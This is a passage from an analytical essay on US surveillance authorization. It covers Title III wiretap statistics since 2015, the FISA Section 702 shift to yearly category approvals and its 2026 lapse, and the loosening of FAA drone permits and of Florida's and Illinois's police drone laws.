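| 2015 | 4,148 | 79% | $42,216 | 1,369 |
| 2016 | 3,168 | 61% | $74,949 | 777 |
| 2022 | 2,406 | 51% | $101,837 | 389 |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 50% | $1,711,436 | 387 |
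| 2024 | 2,297 | 49% | $80,730 | 558 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 51% | $92,963 | 329 |

Several of these numbers are misleading. The average cost for 2023 is absurdly high because Suffolk County, New York, reported spending $4.5 billion. The apparent collapse in the drug share between 2015 and 2016 may have happened because officials moved many drug cases into "other" offences, a category that includes some drug crimes. Together, the two categories made up 84% of wiretaps in 2015, 82% in 2016 and 83% in 2025.

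Missing reports are a bigger problem, because the costs, arrests and intercepted messages appear in the prosecutor's report. When the Office published its figures, prosecutors had not reported on a third of the wiretaps authorized in 2015. Some hold reports back to protect an open investigation and file them later. In a 2021 study, which the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder quotes in *Warranted wiretapping?*, the Federal Judicial Center warned that every county prosecutor might have a "unique interpretation" of what to report and when.

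Late reports change the totals substantially. The count for 2013 rose from an initial 3,576 to 5,127 in the 2023 edition, so 2015, the year with the highest initial count, may not have been the true peak. The 2023 edition reports a 59% fall from 2013 to 2023, but it compares the revised count for 2013 with the initial count for 2023. Using initial counts for both years, the fall is 41%. The drop from 4,148 in 2015 to 1,735 in 2025 also compares initial counts, so it is a fairer measure than the 59% figure.

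AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile publish how many wiretaps they carry out, and Granick and colleagues cite an analysis in which the companies' combined count was three times the courts' official total. Different ways of counting could explain part of the gap, for example if one order leads to requests to several companies. Nobody has reconciled the two sets of figures, so the official ones are better evidence of the trend than of the true number.

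### Why wiretaps fell after 2015

Most of the decline happened in state courts. State judges authorized 2,745 wiretaps in 2015 and 862 in 2025, while the federal figure fell from 1,403 to 873. California accounts for a good part of the state decline. Its reported applications halved in 2016, making up about half of that year's drop in state wiretaps. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts did not say why.

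Encryption is the most common explanation for the fall in wiretaps. In 2015, investigators encountered it in 13 wiretaps and failed to decipher 11. In 2025, they encountered it in 525 and failed in 486, or roughly a third of the wiretaps they installed. Prosecutors may not apply for a wiretap if they expect it to take up a month of an agent's time and yield unreadable text. But the timing fits only partly, because wiretaps fell by almost 1,000 in 2016, when investigators reported encryption in just 125.

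Cost and workload may also have discouraged applications. The average tap cost more than twice as much in 2025 as in 2015. Zuckerman Spaeder notes that the average wiretap in 2020 intercepted over 5,000 non-incriminating communications, more than double the number in 2010.

Police may also have found an easier way to get the same messages. Connolly points out that Title III governs access to an email as it arrives, while a search warrant is enough for one already in storage. An agent who can wait a day can therefore avoid the senior approval, the necessity statement and the 30-day limit. This would resemble the FBI's planting of bugs in the 1950s to avoid applying for taps. For emails older than 180 days, the law in theory requires only a subpoena, which many agencies can issue themselves, though most providers have insisted on a warrant since an appeals court ruling in 2010. The wiretap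 reports do not count warrants for stored messages, so they cannot show how many agents have switched.

The decline also has more ordinary causes. Reported wiretaps fell by 26%, from 3,225 to 2,377, in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. In 2025 the Drug Enforcement Administration reported 416 wiretaps, down from 1,157, a bigger drop than the national one. The agency said it had cleared a historic backlog in 2024 and returned to its usual level. The investigations office of the Department of Homeland Security went from 133 to 23, which it attributed to government shutdowns, staff losses and new enforcement priorities. Some of the decline may come from how wiretaps are counted, because the Office now leaves out returns that fail its quality checks, a rule that its 2015 report does not mention.

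None of these explanations involves stricter judges or a stricter law.

### Was it mission creep?

The yearly figures behind Granick and colleagues' complaint end in 2017, when judges authorized 3,813 wiretaps. The 2025 total is close to the 2004 total. Growth in wiretaps under an authorization law can evidently reverse, though a reader in 2019 would have had little reason to expect it.

The decline weakens their argument less than it seems to, because the number of orders is a poor measure of how much the government intercepts. The average wiretap picked up 658 communications in 1977, of which 40% were incriminating, and 5,989 in 2017, of which 20% were. Across all installed wiretaps, the total rose from roughly 400,000 communications to 14.5 million. Texting inflates the later figure, since one conversation may now run to dozens of messages. Even so, a federal wiretap in Pennsylvania in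 2016 took in more than three million calls and messages in 60 days, which Congress can hardly have had in mind when it set a 30-day limit in 1968.

Comparing thousands of wiretap orders today with a few hundred federal taps a year before 1968 relies on a weak baseline, because no one knows how many taps state and local police ran in those years, with or without a judge. The comparison is meant to show only that Title III did not prevent the increase, which it may not have caused.

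The first official review of the law was much more favorable. The National Wiretap Commission, set up by Congress, reported in 1976. Most members called electronic surveillance indispensable and found that Title III's procedures had effectively limited the invasion of privacy. A "substantial minority" concluded from the same evidence that wiretaps had helped in only a limited number of cases and had discouraged ordinary detective work. The majority also believed that wiretaps could help solve federal crimes not yet on the list. This gave Congress some evidence for lengthening the list, which counts against the charge that it grew thoughtlessly, at least in the early years. Granick and colleagues describe no later review of this kind.

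The Commission and its critics were judging different systems. In 1976 judges authorized 686 wiretaps, mostly on fixed telephones, and an agent could stop listening when the conversation turned to family. The Commission's majority may well have been right about that system, but its finding is weak evidence about a tap that copies every message on a phone for a month, in a case where the defendant cannot invoke the Act's suppression rule.

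### States without a wiretap law

A state judge may issue a wiretap order only if a state statute provides for it. The Office counted 44 states with such a law in 2025, down from 45 the year before, and did not explain the change. Local police in the other six states cannot get a wiretap order from their own courts. They can still use the New York workaround of the 1950s in reverse, by taking a case to federal agents, who may tap a phone in any state with a federal judge's approval.

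These six states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens without authorization, but the comparison is weak because federal wiretaps are still available there. The wiretap reports also don't cover whether police in those states solve fewer drug cases. Wiretap use varies widely among the 44 states that do have a law. Only 24 of them reported any wiretaps in 2025, so for that year the other 20 looked much like the six without a law. California alone accounted for 37% of all state wiretaps. How much a state's police wiretap seems to depend less on whether the state has a law than on what its local prosecutors are used to doing.

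## 1978 to 2026: foreign intelligence surveillance, from single orders to yearly approvals

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, ended most of the exception that Roosevelt had made in 1940. Officials who wanted to wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence needed a judge's order for that target. In 2008 Congress added a second route, Section 702, under which a court approves broad categories of surveillance once a year and officials choose the targets. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but the last yearly approval is still in effect, so the agencies are still collecting intelligence under that approval.

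### One order for each target

Congress had two main reasons to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). First, the Supreme Court had declined to decide whether a president could order foreign intelligence wiretaps without a warrant, although some lower courts had ruled that the president could. Second, the Church Committee had found that the executive branch had long spied on Americans because of their politics, without any real security concern.

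The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The Chief Justice chooses its eleven members from federal district judges. They usually hear only the government's side. Their orders are secret, though the government often publishes opinions months later with parts blacked out. If the court refuses an application, the government can appeal to a separate review court.

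If the FBI thinks a trade official in Chicago is running spies, an agent can apply for a wiretap by swearing to the facts, with the Attorney General's approval. The judge must find probable cause that the official is an agent of a foreign power and that he uses, or is about to use, the phone line in question. The main question is whom the target works for, rather than whether there is evidence of a crime, as under Title III. Foreign intelligence must be a significant purpose of the tap but need not be the only one.

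Officials can conduct surveillance without a court order in an emergency. The Attorney General can also approve up to a year of surveillance on lines that only foreign powers use, if it is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

The court issued 352 individual orders in 2023, 342 in 2024 and 278 in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies. The 2025 orders covered about 606 targets, 49 of them Americans, a term that here includes permanent residents and American companies. The totals include both approvals and refusals, so they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate. In January 2025 the court rejected an FBI application involving a classified technique because the government had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each place the FBI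 wanted to monitor.

### The change of 2008

FISA's drafters meant to exclude foreigners abroad from the law, as the House Intelligence Committee (2023) explains. By 2008 many of them were using American internet companies, so agencies often had to collect their messages inside the United States, where FISA could require a court order.

The numbers were only one cause of the change. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration decided that FISA was too burdensome and collected communications without using it. When the program became public in 2005, the administration took it to the FISA court. In January 2007 the court let officials decide whether there was probable cause to link a person to Al Qaeda. When the program came up for renewal that May, the court took over that decision, so each target needed separate approval. The administration told Congress that this took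 "considerable resources" and left an "intelligence gap". Congress passed a temporary fix in August 2007 and Section 702 in July 2008.

Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send certifications to the court, each describing a category of foreign intelligence. They attach procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. The court checks whether the certifications and procedures comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and may require changes before approving them for up to a year.

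Suppose an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) suspects a man in Istanbul of brokering missile parts. The analyst records why he is probably a foreigner outside the United States and why his email account should yield intelligence in the weapons category. The agency then orders his American email provider to hand over his messages. The court never rules on him individually, but Justice Department lawyers review the analyst's decision afterwards. If he writes to a freight company in Ohio, the NSA gets those emails too, which officials call incidental collection.

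The agencies had an estimated 349,823 such targets in 2025, up from 268,590 two years earlier and nearly 580 times the number under individual orders. The figure is an overestimate, because two email addresses count as two targets unless an agency knows that one person uses both. Even so, at the 2025 rate of about two targets per order, individual approval would have required about 160,000 orders, or 40 a day for each of the court's eleven judges.

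The court can still refuse to approve a category. In 2024 Congress added international drug trafficking to FISA's definition of foreign intelligence, and the government applied for a drugs certification. The court turned it down in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not state the stricter test that FISA sets for information about Americans. The government rewrote the procedures and won approval in April. Unlike a refusal in a single case, the correction applied to every future target in the category.

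### Searching for Americans

Section 702 forbids targeting Americans, but agencies can search the database for Americans' messages by name, phone number or email address without a warrant. The search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Until 2024, the FBI could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes.

The FBI broke these rules in more than 278,000 searches between 2020 and early 2022, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online reference article. Employees searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, donors to a congressional campaign, journalists, members of Congress and victims of crime. The court called the violations "persistent and widespread".

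In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and tightened the rules. FBI searches now exclude Section 702 data unless an employee chooses to include it, writes down a reason, and gets approval from a supervisor or lawyer. Searches for elected officials, candidates or journalists generally need the deputy director's approval. The Justice Department must audit every FBI search for an American within 180 days. Congress also banned searches that look only for evidence of a crime, except to avert a threat to someone's life or safety, or to meet legal duties to preserve or disclose evidence.

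The FBI used 119,383 search terms about Americans in 2022, according to the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The table gives the figures for later years. The FBI counts each year from December to November.

| Year | Targets under individual orders | Section 702 targets | FBI search terms about Americans | NSA, CIA and counterterrorism center search terms about Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
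| 2023 | 759 | 268,590 | 57,094 | 3,755 |
| 2024 | 602 | 291,824 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 606 | 349,823 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The FBI's total had already halved before Congress acted, and the 2024 law partly codified changes the FBI had begun making on its own. The law therefore explains only part of the 94% fall. ODNI attributes the fall to technical and policy controls and to caution among staff who were learning the new rules. The other agencies doubled their use of such terms in 2024, and together they now use slightly more than the FBI.

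The counts measure use and provide little information about misuse. A term counts once no matter how often the FBI searches it, but if an employee runs fifty terms together and one belongs to an American, all fifty count. Goitein (2026), in testimony published by the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

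Use of the new exceptions has varied. The FBI reported no searches under the exception for threats to life in the year to November 2025. Searches to meet evidence duties rose from 113 to 1,081, which ODNI attributes to variation in the number and type of court cases. FBI staff opened the results of 245 crime-only searches.

In March 2026, the court found what Senator Ron Wyden, a long-time critic of the program, called "major compliance problems". CyberScoop reported that the court renewed the program for a year but blocked certain tools for analyzing communications, and that the Justice Department appealed. The ruling shows that serious violations can occur even when search counts are low, but outsiders cannot judge how serious these were. The 2024 law gave the government 180 days to review important opinions for release. That period would have ended in September, but this opinion was still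 secret in early December.

### The renewal that failed

Congress has set an expiry date each time it has passed Section 702, and it has usually changed the law when that date approached. The 2024 version was due to expire on April 20, 2026. House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal, then failed to pass the 18-month renewal that President Trump had demanded, according to Michigan Public's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). Congress settled for an extension to April 30. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that included heavier criminal penalties for abuse and required written statements from the FBI on its searches about Americans. The next day both chambers instead agreed to a six-week extension.

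*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support collapsed that spring after Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead ODNI temporarily. On June 11 the House failed to pass another short extension, and the law expired the next day.

Collection continued after the repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain in effect until they expire, and that companies must keep obeying them. The March approval runs until March 17, 2027. After that, the government will generally need an individual order for each target whose messages it collects inside the United States. The repeal also removed the sections that required a judge's order before the government targeted an American abroad for foreign intelligence.

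Senior Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley had already written to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on June 6, urging the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would return to Roosevelt's 1940 method.

In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. Some lawmakers from both parties wanted to do so before January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that as of November 18 negotiators had not decided whether to include the restoration in the annual defense bill. More than 25 civil society groups opposed doing so and asked for a warrant requirement.

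Because of the expiry date, those who wanted the power had to act to keep it, an arrangement Friedman recommends for police surveillance. This gave opponents leverage in 2026. But the rule that keeps existing orders in force after expiry let the agencies continue collecting for nine months without a vote, which made the deadline much less urgent.

### What the move to categories gained and lost

Defenders of Section 702 say that individual orders were never meant for foreigners abroad, so yearly approval gives those foreigners more court protection than the 1978 law did. They also point to the government's statement that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, his morning intelligence summary, relies on the program. That figure measures how much analysts use the program, but not how much of the same intelligence individual orders would have produced.

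*Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to search and read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax agency. The surveillance court has agreed four times. Critics reply that the government obtained the Ohio company's emails without showing a judge a reason to suspect the company. In February 2025 a federal trial court became the first to require a warrant for searches that use an American's identifiers, unless an exception applies. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* notes that the case is on appeal.

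The record of 2020 to 2022 also supports the critics. Later audits did catch the violations, and the FBI's searches fell sharply after the rules tightened. But by the time auditors find an improper search, someone may already have read the emails, and auditing depends on the agency keeping complete records of what it does.

When uses multiplied, Congress moved the court from approving each one to approving categories, and relied on audits for the rest of the oversight. Officials choose more targets when they don't need an order for each one, so the 349,823 targets don't prove that Congress had to make this change. Congress also kept individual orders for targeting Americans, which fits Biber and Ruhl's advice to use specific permits where the risk is high. The history is a limited guide to domestic laws because most people affected were foreigners abroad, who have less say in American politics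 than the people a domestic law would cover.

Requiring a warrant for searches would bring back individual approval at the point where Americans are most exposed. This looked unworkable when the FBI searched 119,383 terms a year. At 7,413 terms, the court could still receive up to 27 times as many applications as it issued individual orders in 2025, though it might manage with more judges. The FBI used at least 786 of those terms mainly to protect the person it was searching for, such as the target of a foreign hacker. A judge would struggle to find probable cause against a victim, so the law would need an exception for victims, and its use would also have to be audited.

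## 2012 to 2026: permission to fly drones and permission to watch with them

Police who want to send a camera drone over a street need two kinds of permission. Permission to fly comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft and mainly considers whether the drone could hit a plane or fall on someone. According to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2021), no federal statute or regulation expressly covers government drone flights that invade people's privacy, so permission to watch depends on state law and the Fourth Amendment.

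The rules on flying drones and on using them for surveillance were once strict. In the early 2010s hardly any business could fly a drone legally, and in 2013 Florida and Illinois barred their police from gathering information by drone except in a few listed cases. Both sets of rules are much looser now. The FAA relaxed its rules after handling thousands of applications, most of them alike, while Florida's legislators relaxed theirs without any official count of how often police flew drones or why.

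### An exemption for each operator

Aircraft normally need an airworthiness certificate, and the FAA had no rules that let a business fly a small drone without one. Hobbyists could fly under a special rule for model aircraft. An owner could therefore legally fly a drone for fun but not use the same drone to photograph a house for an estate agent.

Section 333 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 let the government exempt drones that could fly safely without a certificate. The FAA began granting exemptions in September 2014. An applicant described the drone and the planned work, named the regulations it wanted relief from, and explained why the flights would be safe. Early reviews took as long as 215 days, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). An operator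 also had to get a separate certificate for each block of airspace, which could take another 60 days (General Aviation News, 2015).

The FAA decided each application separately, but each exemption covered an operator's business rather than one flight. One photographer's entry in the FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* lists real estate, snorkelling, yacht sales, golf courses and weddings.

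Within seven months the FAA began moving towards standing permission. In March 2015 it started giving exemption holders a blanket certificate to fly anywhere in the country up to 200 feet, except near airports and in other restricted areas. It raised the ceiling to 400 feet a year later. In April 2015 it introduced "summary grants", in which contractors used a template to check whether an application closely resembled one the FAA had already approved. The FAA granted 34 exemptions in March 2015 and 314 in May, and its final list has 5,541.

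According to Precision Farming Dealer, a trade publication, the drone industry's association, AUVSI, analyzed the first 3,136 exemptions and found that they covered 38 kinds of business, but 2,557 of them included aerial photography. The uses were similar and the FAA considered small drones low-risk, conditions under which Biber and Ruhl recommend general permits. After two thousand photography applications, reviewing another one separately was unlikely to teach the agency anything.

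### What the FAA knew about permit holders

The inspector general's auditors found that the FAA did not check whether operators met the conditions of their exemptions, either before or after granting them. It relied on what applicants wrote. Some holders flew without the pilot's licence their exemptions required. Another flew one mile from a major airport, although his exemption required him to stay five miles away. He told the FAA that he hadn't read and understood the document, and the FAA sent him a warning letter.

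The FAA often did not know where permit holders were flying. It recorded only a mailing address, which could be the address of the lawyer who filed the application. One operator flew in 12 places across six states in a month.

Exemption holders had to send the FAA a report of their flights every month. The reports went to the air traffic office, which did not routinely analyse them or share them with the safety inspectors. One operator's reports showed for four months that it was flying at night, which its exemption prohibited, but nobody at the FAA read them until a complaint led an inspector to ask for them.

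Penalties were light. By April 2016 the FAA had opened 30 enforcement actions and closed 18, collecting $22,805, or about $1,270 per closed case. But in another case it proposed a $1.9 million penalty for 47 unauthorized flights in congested airspace and over cities. Its policy was to educate operators before punishing them, and it had sent at least 625 educational letters.

Many violators had no exemption. Pilots and others reported more than 1,100 drone sightings in 2015, up from 238 in 2014. The FAA had not verified the reports, but in most of those the auditors analysed, the drone was at or above the 400-foot limit. The agency often couldn't find out who was flying. In December 2015 it began requiring owners of small drones to register, and it had more than 500,000 registrations within a year.

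### A general rule, with waivers

In August 2016 a general rule called Part 107 took effect and replaced most of the exemptions. A pilot who passes a knowledge test may fly a drone under 55 pounds for business, below 400 feet, in daylight and within the pilot's sight, without seeking approval for each job. The test addressed one of the auditors' complaints, that nobody had checked whether exemption holders understood their limits. Congress replaced section 333 in 2018.

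Pilots can apply for a waiver of these limits by showing that the flight would be just as safe. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018) found that the FAA had turned down 73% of requests to waive operating limits, such as those on flying over people or out of the pilot's sight. By comparison, judges had refused about one in 1,660 wiretap applications.

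The difference doesn't prove that the FAA reviewed applications more carefully than the judges did. Wiretap applications come from prosecutors who know what a judge expects, while many drone applicants were small businesses. The auditors said the FAA had trouble getting enough information from applicants, handling the volume of requests and explaining its refusals, so some of the 73% it refused must have been safe flights with bad paperwork. They also warned that delays could lead operators to fly without approval, and noted that the FAA had inspected few operators. GAO, Congress's audit agency, later reported that FAA officials recognized the process was complex and planned better guidance.

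General Aviation News (2020) reported that, by AUVSI's count, 3,636 of the 3,946 waivers the FAA had granted (92%) let pilots fly at night. Only 112 allowed flights over people.

In 2021 the FAA changed its general rule to let pilots who have passed an updated test or taken training fly at night without a waiver, as long as the drone carries a flashing light visible for three miles. It also began allowing some flights over people, with requirements that depend on the drone's size. Sustained flight over an open-air crowd remained restricted, and the drone must broadcast its identity and location.

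This looks like a good model for turning individual decisions into a standing permission. Thousands of waivers had shown which limit caused the most trouble, and the new rule kept the main safeguards and applied them to everyone. But there was less safety evidence than one might expect from so many waivers. Three years earlier, the auditors had found that the FAA had limited access to data on operators, inspections and risks, so it knew much more about what pilots had asked to do than about how they had then flown.

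### Flying out of sight

Under Part 107, most commercial drones still need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explained in August 2026. This is awkward for companies that inspect power lines, and for emergency services after a disaster that covers dozens of miles.

The FAA has proposed Part 108, a general rule for such flights. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, it would cover package delivery, farming, surveying and public safety. Drones would take off from controlled sites and stay below 400 feet, within FAA-approved boundaries.

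Congress told the FAA in 2024 to propose the rule within four months, but the agency took until August 2025. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to finish the final version by February 1, 2026, and it missed that deadline too (DroneXL, 2026). Congress's deadline for the final version is December 7, 2026. The White House received the rule on July 10 and was still reviewing it on December 3, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

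The main dispute is over right of way. Under the proposal, pilots of crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones, though not near airports, in the busiest airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January, and GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. Night flying was easier to permit because nearly all the requirements fell on the drone pilot, who needed a test and a light, whereas Part 108 would put a new duty on crewed-aircraft pilots who had not applied for any permission.

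The delay matters to police departments that want to use drones as first responders, sending them to the address of an emergency call, often before officers arrive. The address may be miles away, so the pilot soon loses sight of the drone. Government agencies can fly under Part 107 or under a separate certificate for public aircraft. Many choose Part 107, so they need a waiver to fly out of sight, as businesses do.

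### Two bans on police watching

When Florida passed its Freedom from Unwarranted Surveillance Act in April 2013, few police agencies had drones. The act's supporters argued that drones were so cheap and easy to launch that police would be tempted to use them simply to watch people gather. David Royse, of the News Service of Florida, reported that Senator Joe Negron asked colleagues to imagine King George sending a drone to hover over the Boston Tea Party. Representative Ritch Workman, another sponsor, compared the bill to what legislators had done about phone tapping 30 years earlier. The House passed it unanimously.

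The bill had begun as a broader ban, but legislators added exceptions on its way through. The Florida Legislature's *Freedom from Unwarranted Surveillance Act* (2013) barred police from using a drone "to gather evidence or other information", except in three cases:

- The US Secretary of Homeland Security had determined from credible intelligence that there was a high risk of a terrorist attack.
- A judge had signed a warrant for the drone.
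- Police had reasonable suspicion that they needed to act quickly, for example to save a life, stop a suspect escaping or find a missing person.

Only the warrant requires a judge to decide on a particular flight. In urgent cases, officers use their own judgment and need only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the probable cause required for a warrant. The Act described its urgent purposes as "including, but not limited to" a missing-person search, so the list of exceptions was open-ended from the start.

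The Illinois General Assembly's *Freedom from Drone Surveillance Act*, also from 2013, had the same three exceptions, with tighter conditions. A warrant lasted 45 days, though a judge could renew it. An urgent flight could last no more than 48 hours, and the police chief had to report it to the local prosecutor within 24 hours. Illinois added two exceptions, for missing-person searches unconnected to a criminal investigation and for photographs of crime and crash scenes. Police had 30 days to destroy what they gathered, unless a supervisor kept it as likely evidence or for an investigation or trial.

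### The lists in 2013 and now

The table compares police uses in Florida's 2026 statute with those in Illinois's list, which dates from June 2023.

| Police use | Florida | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism warning | 2013 | 2013 |
| Warrant | 2013; since July 2026 it may cover "an area or areas" | 2013; 45 days, renewable |
| Urgent need | 2013; no time limit or report | 2013; 48 hours, with a report to the prosecutor |
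| Missing people | 2013, as an urgent need | 2013; now also covers search and rescue |
| Crime and crash scenes | 2021 | 2013; private property needs a warrant or consent |
| Crowds and events | 2021 for any crowd of 50 or more; wider since 2025 | By 2023, for parades and special events with posted notice |
| Traffic management | 2021; no tickets based on the footage | Only while monitoring an event |
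| Disasters | No separate police entry; since 2021 state and local bodies may assess damage | By 2023; no official declaration needed |
| Emergency calls | No separate entry | By 2023; only to find or help victims and coordinate responders |
| Guarding elected officials | 2025 | None |
| Inspecting buildings for local government | None | By 2023 |
| Showing the public how a drone works | None | By 2023; no recording |

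Illinois went from five exceptions to ten, and Florida's police exceptions went from three to seven. Florida's full list has 18 because legislators also restricted drone surveillance by private people and other public bodies. They then had to add exceptions for utilities, mapping companies, delivery firms and tax assessors, whose uses mostly have little to do with watching people.

### How Florida's exceptions grew

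Legislators proposed an exception for crime scenes in 2018 and exceptions for large events and crowds in 2019, according to *DDIC*, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' list of drone bills. None became law at the time. The 2021 bill contained all three ideas, along with traffic management.

Its sponsor, Senator Tom Wright, argued that 37 counties already had helicopters, which flew without restriction, while other counties had no way to look from the air. He said a drone over a crowd could show police if opponents were coming to attack the people below. FlaglerLive reported that another supporter, Senator Dennis Baxley, was more worried about private drones than police drones.

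In an interview for WFSU's *Police Could Observe Crowds Of 50 Or More People*, Kara Gross of the American Civil Liberties Union of Florida called the bill "an entire reversal" of the 2013 law. She said that weddings, protests and tailgate parties can all have more than 50 people. She also objected that the bill did not define a crime scene, and asked whether police who think someone is selling drugs in a fenced backyard may record everyone in it.

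Senator Jeff Brandes, who worried that police might combine drones with facial recognition, won an amendment on using drones to watch crowds. It requires an agency to have rules on storing and releasing the images and on people's constitutional rights, and the agency's head must authorize the use in writing. The Senate then passed the bill with no votes against.

The new law kept the ban, and police still need a warrant for a flight that fits no exception. Bay News 9 (2021) therefore went too far in reporting that the law deleted the warrant requirements, as did Gross with "entire reversal". But the law did permit the practice that the 2013 sponsors had cited as their reason for a ban. The safeguard is also weak by the standards of Title III, because the person who authorizes the flight is in charge of the officers who want it.

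The helicopter argument is the best case for the change. It makes little sense to let police photograph a crash from a helicopter but not from a drone that costs far less. For watching crowds, though, the low cost is the problem. The expense of a helicopter will probably keep a police chief from sending one to watch a street fair, and drones remove that limit. The 2013 sponsors had made this point, and Wright's comparison does not address it.

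Illinois's rule covers the backyard case Gross asked about. Police there need a warrant or consent to photograph a crime scene on private property, and must try to photograph only the scene. Florida could have copied that rule, then eight years old, and still given police everything they wanted at a roadside crash.

Florida later widened some of the uses it had already permitted. The Washington Examiner's *Proposed bill seeks to expand Florida law enforcement drone use* describes a 2020 law that let civilian staff at two state agencies, the Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission and the Florida Forest Service, fly drones to control invasive species and wildfires. A later law extended this to all employees. In 2021 the crowd exception covered "an aerial perspective" of a crowd, and in 2025 legislators added flights to "provide or maintain" the crowd's safety, according to the Florida House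 of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2025). The 2025 law also let police use drones to guard elected officials, and the House passed it by 114 votes to none.

The latest change, in effect since July 2026, lets a judge issue a warrant for a drone search of an "area or areas" where evidence of a crime "might reasonably be found". The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2026) shows that this was one clause in a bill mostly about other things, such as how long police have to search a seized computer. The House passed the bill 115 to 0. The clause may be harmless if officers use it to look for a gun in a swamp, but they could also ask a judge to approve flights over a whole neighbourhood. The Fourth Amendment still requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched, so Florida's courts will have to decide how large an area can be.

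### How Illinois's exceptions grew

Illinois's newer exceptions are narrower. Police may fly drones at a parade or special event only if notices announcing them have been posted at the site for at least 24 hours. Before people arrive, police may make maps and plan routes, but may not record anything that identifies people or use the recordings in a prosecution. During the event they may watch for listed dangers, including an unauthorized vehicle, a broken barricade or an interrupted parade route. These examples suggest the drafters were thinking of an attack on a parade.

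The emergency-call exception directly covers a first-responder program. When a dispatcher sends help, it lets police fly a drone only to find victims, help with their immediate needs or coordinate the responders. Flying to look for a suspect would need a different exception, such as urgent need.

In 2026 Florida created a grant program for first-responder drones before its legislators had decided what the limits on their use should be. The program offers up to $50,000 per drone and $250,000 per agency. The Florida Statutes' *Searches and seizure using a drone* (2026) has no exception for answering emergency calls, so agencies will presumably rely on the one for urgent need. That exception works for a shooting or a drowning but is a stretch for a noise complaint, and the officer decides which calls qualify.

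### Penalties and evidence of compliance

Both states keep unlawfully gathered information out of court, but Florida's rule is firmer. Its text bars the evidence from any criminal prosecution in the state, without exceptions. Illinois courts presume the information is inadmissible, but prosecutors can overcome that presumption by proving one of the exceptions judges have made to the ordinary rule for illegal searches. These exceptions include good faith, which has already weakened suppression under Title III.

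In both states, each new exception also reduces the evidence that the rule can exclude. Before 2021, a Florida defendant could have challenged drone photographs of a crime scene that police took without a warrant or an urgent reason, but such photographs are now lawful.

In Florida, people can also sue an agency that breaks the law. Since October 2025, a private person who knowingly uses a drone to spy on someone on private property has faced up to a year in jail, or up to five years if they also distribute the images. Police and other officials are exempt from these penalties when acting in the course of their work, whereas an agent who taps a phone unlawfully can, at least in theory, be prosecuted under Title III.

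Unlike Title III, Florida's drone law doesn't require anyone to notify the target afterwards, so someone watched in a fenced garden may never learn that they have grounds to sue.

Public reports could help, but Florida's law doesn't require agencies to log or report their flights. The only paperwork it requires for a flight, apart from a warrant, is the written authorization for watching a crowd, which stays in the agency's files. A 2015 bill would have made agencies report their drone use every year to the state police department, which would then have reported to the governor and legislature. In 2021, Senate staff had to rely on emails from the sheriffs' and police chiefs' associations to learn that 30 sheriff's offices and 59 of the 133 police departments that replied owned drones. The staff had no figures on how many flights those agencies made, how many had a warrant, or which exceptions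 they used.

Illinois has required a yearly report since its Act took effect. As passed, the Act required each agency to tell a state body how many drones it owned, and the body to publish a report. These counts can show how fast police are buying drones, but not whether they follow the rules. The notice that police chiefs must give prosecutors about urgent flights is more useful because it concerns a particular use. But prosecutors work with the police every day and may want to use the footage, so they are poorly placed to check these flights.

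Florida does closely supervise which drones its police use. Public agencies may buy drones only from manufacturers that the state has approved, and they had to stop using drones from any other manufacturer by January 2023. The state has paid agencies to replace banned drones and arranged for a university center to examine the old ones for security weaknesses. Legislators were evidently able to write detailed rules and pay for checking them, but they did so to address the risk that a foreign manufacturer might see the footage, not the risk that police might record the wrong people.

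### Why the permissions loosened

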